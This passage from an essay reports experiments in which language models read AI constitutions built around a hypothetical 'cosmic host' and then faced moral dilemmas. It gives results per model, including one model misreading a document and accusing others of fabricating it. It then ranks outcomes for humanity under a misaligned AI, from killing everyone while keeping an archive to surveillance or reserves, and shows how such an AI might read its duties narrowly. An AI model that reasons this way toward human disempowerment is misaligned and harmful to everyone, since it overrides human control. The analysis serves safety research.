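*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a companion post from March 2026, reports tests of how current language models respond to these ideas. The experiment started with a draft constitution, a document of principles meant to guide an AI's behavior. Its 37 clauses were modeled on an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic. Language models playing six delegates with different moral outlooks proposed amendments to each clause, and another model combined the amendments. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and a representative of the cosmic host.

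One version of the constitution put the chance that the cosmic host and its norms exist at 10 percent, and another put it at 90 percent. The tested models read either a constitution or nothing before facing 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each dilemma, they could put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or follow the host.

Without a constitution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 prioritized human welfare in 53 percent of scenarios, reducing suffering in 40 percent, and following the host in 7 percent. The 90 percent constitution raised the host's share by only 3 percentage points, or about one scenario in 30. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often after reading it, but mostly chose to reduce suffering instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 already strongly favored reducing suffering, and GPT-5.1 followed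 the host less often with the constitution than without it.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was much easier to influence. It followed the host in 18 percent of its answers with no constitution, about 3 percent with the 10 percent version, and 35 percent with the 90 percent version. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed less, and its rate rose 12 points under the 90 percent constitution.

A further constitution removed all mention of aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the idea of choosing policies that similar agents could all follow. It moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, more than the 90 percent constitution had, which suggests that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to talk of aliens. But the shorter document also left out a rule to prioritize preventing severe suffering. That rule had a strong effect in at least one scenario, which involved trillions of suffering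 simulated beings. Several models stopped giving the host's answer in that scenario after reading the 90 percent constitution.

These results are very tentative. Most tests used only three runs, and some used one. The models read the constitutions in their prompts and were not trained on them, and language models also wrote the scenarios. According to the post, it is hard to tell reasoning from pattern-matching, and one way to check would be to try a constitution of similar length with its logic scrambled. Gemini 3 Pro also misread the 10 percent constitution as saying 90 percent in two panel discussions, and in one of them it accused the other models of making up a more comfortable document.

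The main limitation for premise 6 is that the scenarios were written to make following the host conflict with ordinary human concerns, so they can't show whether cosmic norms would protect humans. They do show that several current models put humans or the prevention of suffering ahead of the host when they have to choose. But developers train these models to behave that way, and in a misaligned AI that training has failed.

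### From a stored record to self-government

If cosmic norms protect only those who can fight back, an AI could follow them and still destroy every trace of humanity. Humans would fare better under other readings of the norms. The main possibilities are as follows, from worst to best for humans.

1. The AI kills everyone but keeps a record of human history, or scans of human brains. This requires only a norm against destroying rare information. In one of the companion post's conversations, two copies of Gemini suggested that humans could make such an archive themselves and release it into space. They would need no norm for that, only somebody to find it.

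2. The AI destroys human bodies and runs copies of the people in pleasant simulations. This requires a norm about welfare that counts a copy as good enough. People who think that a copy of them would be someone else will consider this no better than the record.

3. The AI keeps a small population in a reserve. This requires a norm against wiping out a species or a civilization, with no protection for most of its members. A reserve of 10,000 people would save about one in every 800,000 alive today.

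4. Everyone keeps their life, their home and the sunlight they need, but the AI watches them and prevents them from building a rival. This requires a ban on invasion that covers every individual and treats Earth's sunlight as theirs, with an exception for surveillance.

5. The AI leaves people on Earth and also cures their diseases and protects them from disasters. This requires a duty to help the weak, or a norm that an AI should cherish its makers.

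6. Humans govern themselves and have resources beyond Earth, perhaps a few star systems. This requires the host to treat them as citizens in their own right, with a share that doesn't depend on their power.

Most people who hope that an AI will leave humans alone have at least the fourth outcome in mind, which is also the first that would require the AI to give up much more than the outcomes before it. A reserve could be a habitat in space, which would let the AI take Earth apart at once and avoid the delay that makes leaving the planet intact such a large sacrifice. An AI that followed the norm only to get more paperclips would therefore look for an interpretation that a reserve or a record could satisfy. Oesterheld's warning about exclusion gives it some reason not to, since stronger agents might interpret their duties to it just as narrowly.
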